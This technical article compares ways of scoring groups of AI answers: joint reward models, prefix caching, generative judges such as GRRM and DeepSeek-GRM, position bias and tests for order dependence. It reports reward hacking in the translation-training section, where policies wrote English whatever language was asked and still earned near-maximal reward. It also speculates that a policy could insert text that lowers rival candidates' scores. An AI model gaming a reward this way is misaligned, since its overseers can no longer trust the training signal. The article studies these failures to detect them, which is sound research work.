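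The first term is the work with the weight matrices and the second is attention, counting only the pairs of tokens that the causal mask allows. (The rule of thumb counts all pairs, which is one reason it puts the crossover earlier. Here the two terms are equal at about 27,000 tokens.)

For the video prompt, four separate passes take about 568 trillion operations and the joint pass takes 151 trillion. For the reasoning traces, the separate passes take 348 trillion and the joint pass takes 567 trillion, about 1.6 times as many, even though it processes slightly fewer tokens.

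### What Yang and colleagues measured

Yang and colleagues timed their Molmo2 scorer against a single-response scorer on one H100 GPU and also counted operations.

| Candidates | Input | Reduction in latency | Reduction in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Images and video | About 1.9 times | About 1.8 times |
| 4 | Images | About 2.0 times | About 2.3 times |
| 4 | Video | Up to 3.9 times | Up to 4.0 times |

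These results fit the formula well. Inputs averaged 12,539 tokens on the video benchmarks, so the prompt accounted for nearly all the computation and the saving came close to its maximum of four times. The separate passes also repeat the processing that turns the video into tokens, which the token count leaves out. On the image benchmarks, inputs averaged only 2,636 tokens. The formula gives a saving of 2.3 times when the prompt takes about three times as much computation to process as each answer.

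The team then varied the number of candidates from 2 to 16 on 30 videos. The joint scorer's latency stayed nearly constant, while the single-response scorer's grew in proportion to the number of candidates. The video example above would behave similarly. Going from 2 to 16 candidates raises the joint pass from 12,400 tokens to 15,200, while separate scoring processes eight times as many tokens. A developer with spare GPUs could run the separate passes at the same time, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

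Video prompts aren't always longer than image prompts. With Qwen3-VL as the base model, the same benchmarks averaged 4,896 tokens for images and 2,180 for video, because that model allows up to 16,384 tokens per image but only 768 per video frame. Developers need to count tokens with the model they plan to use.

### A stronger baseline: sharing the prompt

A single-response scorer doesn't have to start from scratch for each candidate, although the one in the comparison so far does.

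In each attention layer, the network computes a key and a value for every token. It uses these lists of numbers to find and retrieve information from that token when processing later ones. *Hydragen* (2024) explains that, because of the causal mask, sequences that start with the same prompt have identical keys and values for that prompt. With prefix caching, a server can compute them once, store them and process only the new answer for each further candidate.

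Prefix caching is standard in the software that runs language models. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of the documentation for the widely used system vLLM, describes it as having almost no drawbacks, because it doesn't change the model's outputs. vLLM divides a sequence into blocks and identifies each block by its own tokens and all the tokens before it. For prompts with images, it adds a fingerprint of the image so that two different pictures with the same question don't share a cache entry.

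A single-response scorer with a cached prompt processes P + NA tokens, exactly as many as a joint scorer. It also needs less attention computation, because no candidate attends to another. The same cost estimate gives these totals for four candidates, in trillions of operations:

| Case | Separate, prompt repeated | Separate, prompt shared | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video prompt, short answers | 568 | 151 | 151 |
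| Short question, long reasoning traces | 348 | 341 | 567 |

Joint scoring therefore saves no operations over separate scoring with a shared prompt, and with long answers it requires far more. Yang and colleagues didn't compare their scorer with a baseline that shares the prompt. Their measurements show the overhead of repeating a long prompt, but not that the network must read the candidates together to avoid it.

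A cache, however, helps only if a request reaches a machine that still holds the prompt's keys and values, and vLLM discards the least recently used blocks when it needs space. Scoring N candidates as N requests also adds scheduling work. *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems For Semantic Job Search* (Wang and Ramachandran, 2026) presents two ways to avoid these problems, each using a single forward pass. In the first, the server processes the candidates as one batch and computes the prompt's keys and values once for the whole batch. In the second, called multi-item scoring, it joins the prompt and all the candidates into one sequence and uses a mask to stop the candidates from attending to one another.

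A masked sequence resembles the input of a multi-response scorer, but it produces the same scores as a single-response scorer. The software also numbers each candidate's tokens as if the candidate came directly after the prompt, so its place in the sequence doesn't affect its score, apart from rounding errors. *DuoLM* (2026), a recommendation system, uses this method with a scoring head like that of a discriminative reward model.

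The LinkedIn labelling system checks a member's profile, 744 tokens on average, against 200 possible qualifications of about 28 tokens each. According to *From Generation to Scoring*, one masked sequence has about 6,400 tokens, compared with 154,000 for separate requests without caching. Throughput on one GPU rose from about 90 labels per second to 4,800. This roughly 50-fold increase exceeds the 24-fold reduction in tokens, possibly because one large request also needs less scheduling. Reordering the qualifications changed at most 0.01 percent of the decisions.

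With short prompts, the gain is small here too. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) reports that sharing a 50-token query across 50 items of 150 tokens each raised throughput by 25 percent. The formula gives an upper estimate of 32 percent.

Prompt sharing also works in training. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) describes putting a prompt, its chosen answer and its rejected answer in one masked sequence. Single-response scorers learn from the same kind of data. Liu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Grouper*, prove that a similar method for GRPO gives the same outputs and weight updates as repeating the prompt. When Li and colleagues shared long prompts during policy training, the policy update ran 6.1 times faster, but the full training run was only 1.90 times faster. Faster reward scoring should likewise speed up the full run by a smaller factor,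 since the policy still has to write all the answers.

### Counting the calls of a pairwise judge

Many generative judges compare two answers at a time. Comparing every pair among N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, or twice as many if the judge reads each pair in both orders. The table applies these counts to the video example and leaves out the text that the judge writes.

| Method | Calls, N = 4 | Calls, N = 16 | Tokens, N = 4 | Tokens, N = 16 |
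|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate passes, prompt repeated | 4 | 16 | 48,800 | 195,200 |
| Separate passes, prompt shared | 4 | 16 | 12,800 | 15,200 |
| Every pair, prompt repeated | 6 | 120 | 74,400 | 1,488,000 |
| One joint pass | 1 | 1 | 12,800 | 15,200 |

Going from 4 candidates to 16 multiplies the number of pairs by 20. Comparing each candidate only with a shared reference answer, or anchor, avoids this growth. When Yang and colleagues tested generative judges, they ran all six comparisons for each group of four, so those judges used much more computation than the joint scorer to reach their accuracy. They also tested MM-RLHF-Reward, a reward model that writes a critique of each answer before scoring it and so needs 2N passes for N answers.

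Caching helps a generative judge less than it helps a scorer, because a scorer is finished once it has processed its input, while a judge must still write its verdict token by token. In *Read Once, Answer Many*, Zhao and Flanigan (2026) point out that the GPU rereads the whole cached prompt from memory for every token of every request. They instead generate the answers to many questions about one document in parallel, so that each step reads the document once for all of them. With 64 to 256 questions per document, this was 3.7 times faster than ordinary prefix caching for an older 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU. For models that store fewer keys and values per token, it was only 1.3 to 1.9 times faster.

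### Choosing a method

With a long prompt and short answers, a joint pass takes about as much computation as separate scoring with a shared prompt. The choice should then depend on accuracy, and Yang and colleagues' results on groups of four are a good reason to try the joint scorer. Separate scoring is still better for filtering answers by a fixed threshold.

With a short prompt and long answers, separate scoring takes less computation, and sharing the prompt saves little more. A developer who still wants to compare the candidates can shorten what the scorer reads. If each 8,000-token reasoning trace ends in a 200-token final answer, a joint pass over the question and the four final answers takes 1,100 tokens instead of 32,300. The scorer then can't detect faulty reasoning behind a good answer, which matters less if users see only the final answer. Feng and colleagues' approach is another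 compromise, because the candidates exchange information through one vector each, and attention among 16 vectors takes almost no computation.

The maximum sequence length also limits how many answers a single pass can score. Yang and colleagues trained with a maximum of 24,576 tokens, which fits about 60 short answers to the video question but only three of the reasoning traces. A GRPO group of 16 such traces would need 128,300 tokens. The group could be split across several sequences, but scores from different sequences might not be comparable.

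## Using a generative judge that reads the whole group

A generative judge reads the prompt and all the candidates, writes a comparison, and ends with a ranking and a score for each candidate. Software then extracts the scores from the text, so the model doesn't need a scoring head. The judge can reason step by step about where the candidates disagree before it gives any scores.

### Why separate scores are so often tied

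The most detailed evidence comes from translation, where two candidates may differ by one important word. A Chinese restaurant notice offers a "seven-five discount", meaning customers pay 75 percent of the price. One candidate translation says everything is 75 percent off, and another says 25 percent off. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-R1 gave both translations 10 out of 10 when it scored them separately. When it scored them together, it gave the wrong translation 1 and the correct one 10. Both translations are fluent, so a judge that sees only one has little reason to check the arithmetic.

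Such ties are a problem for GRPO. If all the candidates in a group score 10, each score equals the group's mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Yang, Cheng and colleagues use the term score saturation for a judge's habit of giving the top mark to candidates of clearly different quality. They measured how often two judges gave the top mark on seven sets of translations:

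| Judge | Share of top marks, scoring separately | Share of top marks, scoring together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28–64% | 22–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19–47% | 3–13% |

Ties are common outside translation too. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67 percent of the pairs tied. Picking the top-scoring answer improved on a random choice by 21 percent as much as a perfect choice would have.

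Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both answers together for 7,000 pairs and asked which was better. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. When one answer was better but separate scoring had tied them, the direct comparison picked the better one 78.5 percent of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart, but its separate scores were too coarse to show the difference. The results are somewhat inflated by 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. Landesberg also warns that pairwise judging doesn't always help when there are four answers.

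### Training GRRM to rank a group

Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are too slow and expensive to score every group during training, so Yang, Cheng and colleagues trained a smaller judge, the Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM). It is based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

The data for GRRM's first stage of training started with about 18,800 source texts in Chinese or English. Each text had two to four sampled translations, and about half of the groups also included a human translation. Gemini-2.5-Pro compared and scored the translations in each group, and GRRM learned from these examples to write a comparison, a ranking and a set of scores.

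The second stage is reinforcement learning, with GRRM itself as the policy. It writes eight judgements of each group and earns a reward for agreeing with Gemini's scores. The first part of the reward is the share of pairs that it puts in the right order. For a group of G candidates,

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in the right order}}{G(G-1)/2}$$

If Gemini gave two candidates the same score, GRRM must do so too. The second part of the reward compares the gap between GRRM's two scores in each pair with the gap between Gemini's. GRRM earns 1 point if the gaps are equal, 0.6 if they differ by one, 0.2 if they differ by two, and nothing otherwise. These points are averaged over the pairs. If the written ranking contradicts the scores, the whole reward is zero.

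Suppose Gemini gave candidates A to D scores of 9, 7, 7 and 3, and GRRM gives them 7, 8, 6 and 4.

| Pair | Gemini's gap | GRRM's gap | Right order? | Points for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | -1 | No | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 | Yes | 0.6 |
| A and D | 6 | 3 | Yes | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 2 | No | 0.2 |
| B and D | 4 | 4 | Yes | 1 |
| C and D | 4 | 2 | Yes | 0.2 |

Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the first part of the score is 0.67. The points for the gaps average 0.33, for a total of 1.00 out of a possible 2. In the first part, swapping the two best candidates lowers the score no more than missing the tie between B and C, which suits GRPO better than best-of-N.

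### How accurately GRRM ranks translations

GRRM learned to match Gemini's judgements, so tests against human judgements are more informative. Five of the test sets contain translations rated by people. The sixth is a hard set of idioms, slang and technical terms, where the judge must rank an expert's translation above one by a language model. The table gives the percentage of pairs ordered correctly, and the average includes the hard set.

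| Judge | Separately, average | Together, average | Separately, hard set | Together, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 56.2 | 70.1 | 51.3 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7 | 67.7 | 47.2 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained as a generative judge | 48.6 | 64.4 (GRRM) | 38.4 | 73.9 (GRRM) |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a Bradley-Terry scoring head | 62.1 | – | 58.8 | – |

Scoring the candidates together raises the average by 14 to 16 points for all three generative judges. Random scores would get 44.7 percent on the hard set, so DeepSeek-R1 did barely better than chance there when it scored candidates separately. However, this test counts a tie as an error, so many of the errors in separate scoring may be ties rather than reversed rankings. In GRPO, a tie gives the policy no signal about which of two candidates is better, whereas a reversed ranking trains it to prefer the worse one.

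Written reasoning didn't help the small judge that scored each answer separately. It did far worse than the Bradley-Terry scorer, which writes no reasoning. One likely reason is that the judge learned from scores that Gemini had also given to each answer separately, so its training labels were probably already saturated. The Bradley-Terry scorer learned from preferences and can return any number, so it rarely produces ties.

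GRRM's lead over the Bradley-Terry scorer comes entirely from the hard set. On the other five sets, the Bradley-Terry scorer averages 62.8 percent and GRRM 62.5 percent. A written comparison seems to help a good deal with idioms and slang but little with ordinary translations.

It's harder to say how much of the 15-point lead on the hard set comes from reading the candidates together and how much from writing out reasoning about them. Yang, Cheng and colleagues also tested MT-Ranker and COMET-poly, two translation scorers that take a second candidate as input but write no reasoning. These scorers got 65.7 and 66.6 percent on the hard set, about halfway between the Bradley-Terry scorer and GRRM. This suggests that reading together and reasoning both help, but the two scorers had different training data and base models. Yang, Cheng and colleagues didn't train a multi-response scorer on GRRM's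 own data, which would be a cleaner test.

### Using GRRM to train translation models

Yang, Cheng and colleagues then used GRRM as the reward for a translation policy, also based on Qwen2.5-7B. After initial supervised training, they trained the policy with GRPO on about 150,000 examples in ten languages, with four candidates per group. DeepSeek-R1's average rating of the policy's translations from English into seven other languages rose from 67.9 to 83.9 out of 100.

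On the hard set, the best version of the policy was about level with DeepSeek-R1, scoring 88.6 against 88.0 into English and 83.3 against 84.4 into Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 also gave these ratings, so the team repeated part of the test with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judges. Both rated the policy above its supervised starting point and above SeedX-PPO, a specialised translation model of the same size, in both directions.

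The team also trained the policy with other rewards, including BLEURT, an older metric that compares a translation with a human one. The table gives average ratings by another judge, gpt-oss-120b.

| Reward used in training | Ordinary texts, into English | Ordinary texts, into Chinese | Hard set, into English | Hard set, into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised start only) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 80.8 | 74.3 |
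| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 83.4 | 81.9 |
| Bradley-Terry scorer | 88.9 | 77.0 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Generative judge, scoring separately | 89.0 | 45.5 | 84.3 | 46.4 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |

Every reward improved translation into English. But the policies trained with the Bradley-Terry scorer or the separate judge often wrote English when asked to translate into another language, a clear case of reward hacking. With the separate judge, the average rating across the seven other languages fell from 65.7 to 8.2. During that training run, the judge's scores rose quickly to near the maximum and then levelled off, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the training had worked.

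GRRM avoided this failure, probably because a translation in the right language stands out beside one in English. Its advantage over the Bradley-Terry scorer is less certain. In a second experiment, the team started from a policy that translates without first writing out its reasoning. The Bradley-Terry scorer then worked well, reaching 85.4 on translating ordinary texts into Chinese, compared with 85.2 for GRRM. The separate judge failed again, with a score of 36.1.

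Because its ranking is relative, GRRM can steer the policy away from a fault only when some candidates don't have it. If all four translations are in English, one still ranks first, and GRPO still makes it more likely. Yang, Cheng and colleagues suggest adding a check on absolute quality. In this example, a simple program that detects the output language would be enough.

GRRM can also pick the best of four translations after training. This raised the supervised policy's average rating from 77.4 to 82.5. The policy trained with GRRM improved only from 87.6 to 88.3, because training had already provided most of the gain that selection could bring.

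### DeepSeek-GRM: criteria, scores and votes

GRRM judges only translations. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge for general requests whose main version has 27 billion parameters. It first writes principles, which are criteria suited to the request, then critiques the answers against them and gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10. It uses the same format for one answer, two or many.

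The principles help only if they are good. In an early test on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1 percent of the time without principles and 75.9 percent with principles it had written itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues then kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, and accuracy rose to 77.8 percent. The weaker Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1 percent without principles to 64.0 percent with its own and 68.0 percent with the filtered ones. The team therefore trained the judge to write better principles as part of each judgement.

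As with GRRM, training begins with examples and continues with reinforcement learning, but the reward is simpler. When there are several answers, a judgement earns +1 if the best answer alone has the highest score, and -1 otherwise. The judgement in the GRRM example above would earn -1, because B scored higher than A. This rule gives no credit for ordering the other answers correctly, but it works with any dataset that identifies the best answer.

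The judge's text is partly random, so running it again can produce different principles and scores. DeepSeek-GRM uses this variation by judging the same group several times, shuffling the answers each time, and adding up the scores. Two answers might tie at 8 in the first judgement, then get 7 and 8 in the second and 9 and 7 in the third, which breaks the tie with totals of 24 and 23. More judgements therefore give a finer scale and average out mistakes.

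Adding up judgements gives bad ones as much weight as good ones. The team therefore trained a meta reward model, a discriminative model that estimates whether a judgement is correct, and counted only the half of the judgements that it rated highest. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Judgements per group | All scores added | Best half added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
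| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Filtering eight judgements works better than adding up 32 unfiltered ones, and takes about a quarter of the compute. The gain from voting is also smaller than it appears from the first row, because a single judgement that always uses the most probable next token averages 69.9 percent, and eight unfiltered votes add only 0.7 points.

A Bradley-Terry scorer built on the same base model averaged 68.6 percent, but its results were more uneven. On questions with checkable answers, it scored 66.7 percent, while a single DeepSeek-GRM judgement scored 59.8. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored only 57.9 percent, compared with 69.0 for DeepSeek-GRM. When the team gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct solutions to the checkable questions, its accuracy on them rose to 91.6 percent. Its main difficulty there was evidently working out the right answer, and a list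 of criteria does little to help with that.

### Four answers at once, or six pairs?

The GRRM results compare scoring candidates together with scoring them separately. A judge can also compare candidates two at a time, so that each judgement includes a second answer. Yang, Ma and colleagues, who built the multi-response scorer in *You Only Judge Once*, tested 13 generative judges both on pairs and on the whole group, using their benchmarks with four answers per prompt. In the pairwise test, the judge compared all six pairs, and the answer with the most wins counted as its choice. In the group test, it chose the best of the four directly. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the judges.

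| Judge | Images, six pairs | Images, direct | Change | Video, six pairs | Video, direct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | 58.8 | 40.0 | -18.8 | 44.9 | 36.0 | -8.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.0 | 52.1 | -12.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 0.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 61.7 | 57.1 | -4.6 | 43.2 | 43.4 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 87.1 | 87.5 | +0.4 | 50.1 | 50.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8 | 67.5 | +6.7 | 49.9 | 50.9 | +1.0 |

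On images, eight of the 13 judges did worse when they chose directly, and five did better. Most of the changes are too small to mean much on a benchmark of 240 prompts. On video, every judge except R1-Reward stayed within three points of its pairwise accuracy.

R1-Reward is the clearest failure, probably because it's a specialised judge built to compare two answers. Size alone doesn't prevent the problem, since InternVL3-78B, the largest open model in the test, lost almost 13 points on images. The mixed results also show that a judge's accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how it will handle a group.

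DeepSeek-GRM, which had groups of several answers in its training data, scored almost the same whether it judged answers in pairs or read the full list. On the parts of RMB with more than two answers, it scored 62.1 percent on helpfulness with pairs and 62.3 percent with the full list. On harmlessness, it scored 57.5 percent with pairs and 57.0 percent with the full list.

Most of the proven benefit of joint reading therefore comes from having at least one other answer to compare with. Landesberg's large improvement was on pairs, and so was GRRM's on the hard set. There is little evidence that a generative judge is more accurate when it reads four answers instead of two, and the main reason to use four is that one call replaces six. A developer should first check that the judge can handle groups as large as those it will score during training. GRRM, for example, was trained on groups of at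 most four, and Yang, Cheng and colleagues warn that it may rank much larger groups less accurately.

### What the written comparison costs

A generative judge takes more time and computation than a scoring head mainly because it writes text after processing the input. Writing a 500-token comparison takes 500 further steps, each depending on the one before. Reading the group together reduces this work, since the judge writes one comparison per group instead of one evaluation per candidate, but it is still much slower than a scoring head. Liu, Wang and colleagues say that this inefficiency limits the use of generative judges in large training runs. Eight judgements can run in parallel with little extra waiting, but they still take about eight times as much computation as one.

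*RankBuffer* (2026) reduces the computation by reusing earlier answers. For each prompt, it stores a short list of past answers in order of quality. The judge finds where each new answer belongs in that list, then ranks together only the new answers that fall into the same gap. In training with groups of eight, the resulting policy averaged 3.8 points higher across four chat and writing benchmarks than the best policy trained on separate scores. It nearly matched the best of the other comparison methods with less than half the judge tokens. The judge still processed 88.8 million tokens for about 32,000 answers, or roughly 2,800 per answer.

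In return, the developer can read the judge's reasons, which Yang, Ma and colleagues say their scorer can't provide. A generative judge may also handle unfamiliar requests better. In a test reported in *GRAM*, a generative judge was less accurate than a discriminative reward model on data like the training data, but more accurate on a different benchmark. That judge predicted only a single label, though, so written reasoning can't explain its advantage.

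For requests that resemble the available preference data, a scoring head is the better default. GRRM's written comparisons did no better than the Bradley-Terry scorer on ordinary translations, and DeepSeek-GRM did worse than its Bradley-Terry counterpart on checkable questions. A generative judge's extra computation is easier to justify when candidates contain plausible mistakes that are noticeable only next to a better answer, as in the hard translation set. It is also easier to justify when the judge selects a final answer or labels training data, because the judge then runs far less often than in a reinforcement learning run.

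## Testing the scorer before training with it

A scorer that evaluates candidates together can have faults that don't show up in its accuracy figure. It may score the same answer differently when the candidates are reordered or when another candidate is replaced. Testing for either fault requires only the scorer and some groups of answers, so a developer can do it before paying for human judgements.

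### Changing the order of the candidates

The first test is to score the same group in several orders. Suppose a scorer gives these scores to four answers:

| Candidate | Score in the order A, B, C, D | Score in the order D, C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | -0.5 | -0.2 |

The winner changes from A to B, and one of the six pairs changes order. Kendall's τ combines the pairs into one number:

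$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{5-1}{6} = 0.67$$

Best-of-N would return a different answer in each case. In GRPO, B's advantage would rise from 0.28 to 1.09, although B is unchanged.

Four candidates have 24 possible orders, but eight are enough for a balanced test: the four rotations of A, B, C, D and the four rotations of the reverse. Across these eight orders, each candidate appears in each position twice, and in every pair each candidate comes before the other four times. The balance within pairs matters under a causal mask, where only the later candidate's score can depend on both texts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme to reorder the score options in a rubric.

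A scoring head returns the same scores for the same input, apart from rounding, so any larger change when the answers are reordered comes from the order. A generative judge that samples its text can also change its verdict by chance. The developer should therefore also run the judge several times with the order fixed, and compare how often its verdict changes then with how often it changes when the answers are reordered.

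### How much the order matters

The measurements closest to a joint scoring head come from recommendation systems. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three language models rank 25 films or books for a user, with the same list presented in 20 different orders. They read each ranking from the probabilities that the model gave to the candidates' labels, which avoids random sampling. The average τ between two of these rankings was 0.58 to 0.70, depending on the model and dataset, so 15 to 21 percent of the pairs of candidates changed order. The models had no training for this task and the lists were long, so a trained scorer with four candidates may do better.

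A scorer's rankings can change with the order of the candidates even if it favours no position on average. Bito and colleagues found that, in one model, candidates late in the list reached the top five more often than early ones. A calibration method called STELLA largely evened this out, and across all models and datasets it was also the best at getting relevant items into the top five. Yet its rankings hardly agreed when the input order changed, with τ below 0.13. A developer should therefore count how often reordering the candidates changes the winner or the relative order of any pair, as well as how often each position wins.

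Generative judges are also sensitive to the order of the answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o rank six or seven answers at once in three ways. They measured position bias as the correlation between the verdict on two answers and the difference in their positions, so zero means no bias. The table gives the results on the Nectar, RM-Bench and MT-Bench datasets.

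| What GPT-4o wrote | Accuracy (percent) | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on every pair | 80.4, 62.1, 80.8 | 0.086, 0.079, 0.033 |
| Pair verdicts, then a full ranking | 82.2, 62.4, 83.7 | 0.092, 0.100, 0.041 |
| A full ranking only | 86.1, 69.9, 86.8 | 0.118, 0.105, 0.056 |

Writing the ranking directly was the most accurate method and the most biased, with GPT-4o tending to favour earlier answers. The correlations are small, but they measure only a consistent preference for early or late positions, so they would not reveal instability like STELLA's.

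The direction of the bias varies from judge to judge. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first of two answers 60 percent of the time, while the team's own judge initially favoured the second. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found similar differences when a judge scores a single answer by picking from a list of five described options. They moved each option through every position, so an unbiased judge would pick each position 20 percent of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, picking it 27.8 percent of the time and the last 16.8 percent. Reordering the options changed the top-ranked answer on 15 to 41 percent of prompts, so a rubric judge that scores each candidate separately also needs to be tested with its options reordered.

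*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of answer order. It tested RRM-7B, a judge that reasons before choosing between two answers, on instruction-following tasks. RRM-7B was right 75.8 percent of the time in one order and 29.6 percent after every pair was swapped, a difference of 46.2 points. With random swaps, it was right 51.0 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. If the better answer was always in the same position before the swap, RRM-7B chose that position about 76 percent of the time when it held the better answer and 70 percent when it held the worse one.

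That difference shows up only because the better answers were mostly in the same position. If half of them had come first and half second, swapping every pair would have left the accuracy about the same, and the bias would have gone unnoticed. Counting how many verdicts change after the swap avoids this problem. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a reward model that compares two videos, changed its preference on 29.9 percent of pairs in one test set and 10.4 percent in another.

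None of these systems is a multi-response scorer with a trained scoring head. Yang and colleagues shuffled the candidates when training theirs, but they don't report how much the trained model's scores change with candidate order. Shuffling in training can't rule out such changes. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) explains that in recommendation models, a score under a causal mask can depend on the candidate's position and on the candidates before it.

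In GRPO, all the candidates come from the same policy, so position bias mostly adds noise if their order is random. It is more harmful if the order is related to the content. For example, software might list answers in the order the policy finishes them, so short answers would tend to come first and a scorer that favours early positions would reward brevity.

### Replacing one candidate

In the second test, a developer scores A, B, C and D, puts a new answer E in A's position, and checks whether the scorer still ranks B, C and D in the same order. A joint scorer can fail because its score for B can also depend on A, while a single-response scorer always passes because its score for B depends only on the prompt and B.

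Under a causal mask, replacing the last candidate can't change the other candidates' scores, so every scorer passes. Replacing the first candidate is the most demanding test, since all the other scores can depend on it. The new answer should have about as many tokens as the old one, or it will also shift the position of everything after it.

Replacing one answer can rightly change the order of the others. If answer E quotes a document showing that answer C has the wrong date, a good joint scorer should lower C's score. The first replacements tested should therefore contain no information about the other answers, such as an off-topic reply or a reworded copy of A. B, C and D should then keep their order. If an informative replacement changes the order, people can judge whether the new order is better.

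The Plackett-Luce model assumes such changes don't happen. The odds of choosing B over C are the exponential of B's score divided by the exponential of C's, whatever else is in the group. Decision theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. A joint scorer can use the same formula in its loss and still lack the property, because its scores for B and C can change with the group.

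This dependence might also give a policy a new way to earn reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a candidate gains when the other candidates' scores fall. Suppose four candidates score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and -0.5, and the one that scores 1.0 is listed first. If something in its text lowers each of the other scores by 0.5, its advantage rises from 0.28 to 0.65, although its own score is the same. A sentence claiming that any answer with a different figure relies on outdated data might have this effect.

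That risk is an inference from the architecture and the GRPO formula, not an experimental result. To test for it, a developer can add such a sentence to the first candidate and check whether the later candidates' scores fall. With a single-response scorer, the sentence might still raise the score of the candidate containing it, but it couldn't lower the others.

### Remedies and their costs

Putting the candidates in random order takes almost no extra work. It prevents a position bias from consistently favouring one kind of answer, but each group's scores still depend on the order it gets. Xu, Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers while training their own judge. Its accuracy then varied by an average of 1.3 points between orders, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B. However, an earlier rubric-based judge with only supervised training varied by 2.5 points, so it's unclear how much the shuffling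 helped.

Averaging results over several candidate orders makes them more stable. When Bito and colleagues combined three random orders, τ rose from 0.58–0.70 to 0.72–0.80. A slower method, which picks the best candidate, removes it, reshuffles the rest and repeats, reached 0.76–0.83 but took 25 sequential passes.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues found that presenting the rubric options in three different orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten orders gave, among judges that improved at all. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Agreement with human ratings improved mainly for judges with a strong bias, so a developer should measure the bias before running the extra passes.

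Three passes can take less than three times the compute of one, because the prompt comes first in every order and a server can cache it. With the 12,000-token video prompt and four 200-token answers from the earlier example, caching reduces the tokens processed across three orders from 38,400 to 14,400. It saves almost nothing when the answers contain long reasoning traces.

A generative judge's accuracy also depends on when the developer combines the results from the two answer orders. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare two answers in both orders, with a tie as a third option. Taking the most probable verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7 percent accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Averaging the probabilities across both orders before choosing a verdict gave 73.1 percent. When the two orders lead to opposite verdicts, the probabilities still show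 which preference was stronger.

Training can also penalise order dependence directly. *Ranked by Position* (2026) describes a penalty for models that score a whole list. For each of M orders, it turns the scores into probabilities as the cross-entropy loss does, after dividing them by a temperature. It then compares the first order with the others:

$$L_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=2}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{(1)} \,\|\, p^{(m)}\big)$$

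For generative judges, *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) adds a reward of +1 if the judge gives the same verdict with the candidates in both orders and -1 if it doesn't. Both methods need extra passes in training but none at scoring time. They also need an ordinary accuracy term, because a scorer that gives every candidate the same score incurs no order penalty.

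If the candidates share position numbers and a mask hides them from one another, as in multi-item scoring, each candidate's score no longer depends on the other candidates or their order. *Ranked by Position* uses this combination as a reference defence. The resulting scorer passes both the order test and the replacement test, but it can no longer compare the candidates.

Feng and colleagues' design, in which the candidates exchange information through one vector each, could be adapted as a compromise. If that exchange used no position numbers, each score could depend on the other candidates but not on the order of the candidates. The replacement test would still be necessary.

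### Measuring accuracy

A scorer can pass both tests and still prefer bad answers, so the third check compares its scores with human judgements. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer ranks the answer people preferred higher. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of groups in which it gives the top score to the answer people ranked first. Kendall's τ measures how closely the scorer's full ranking matches the human one.

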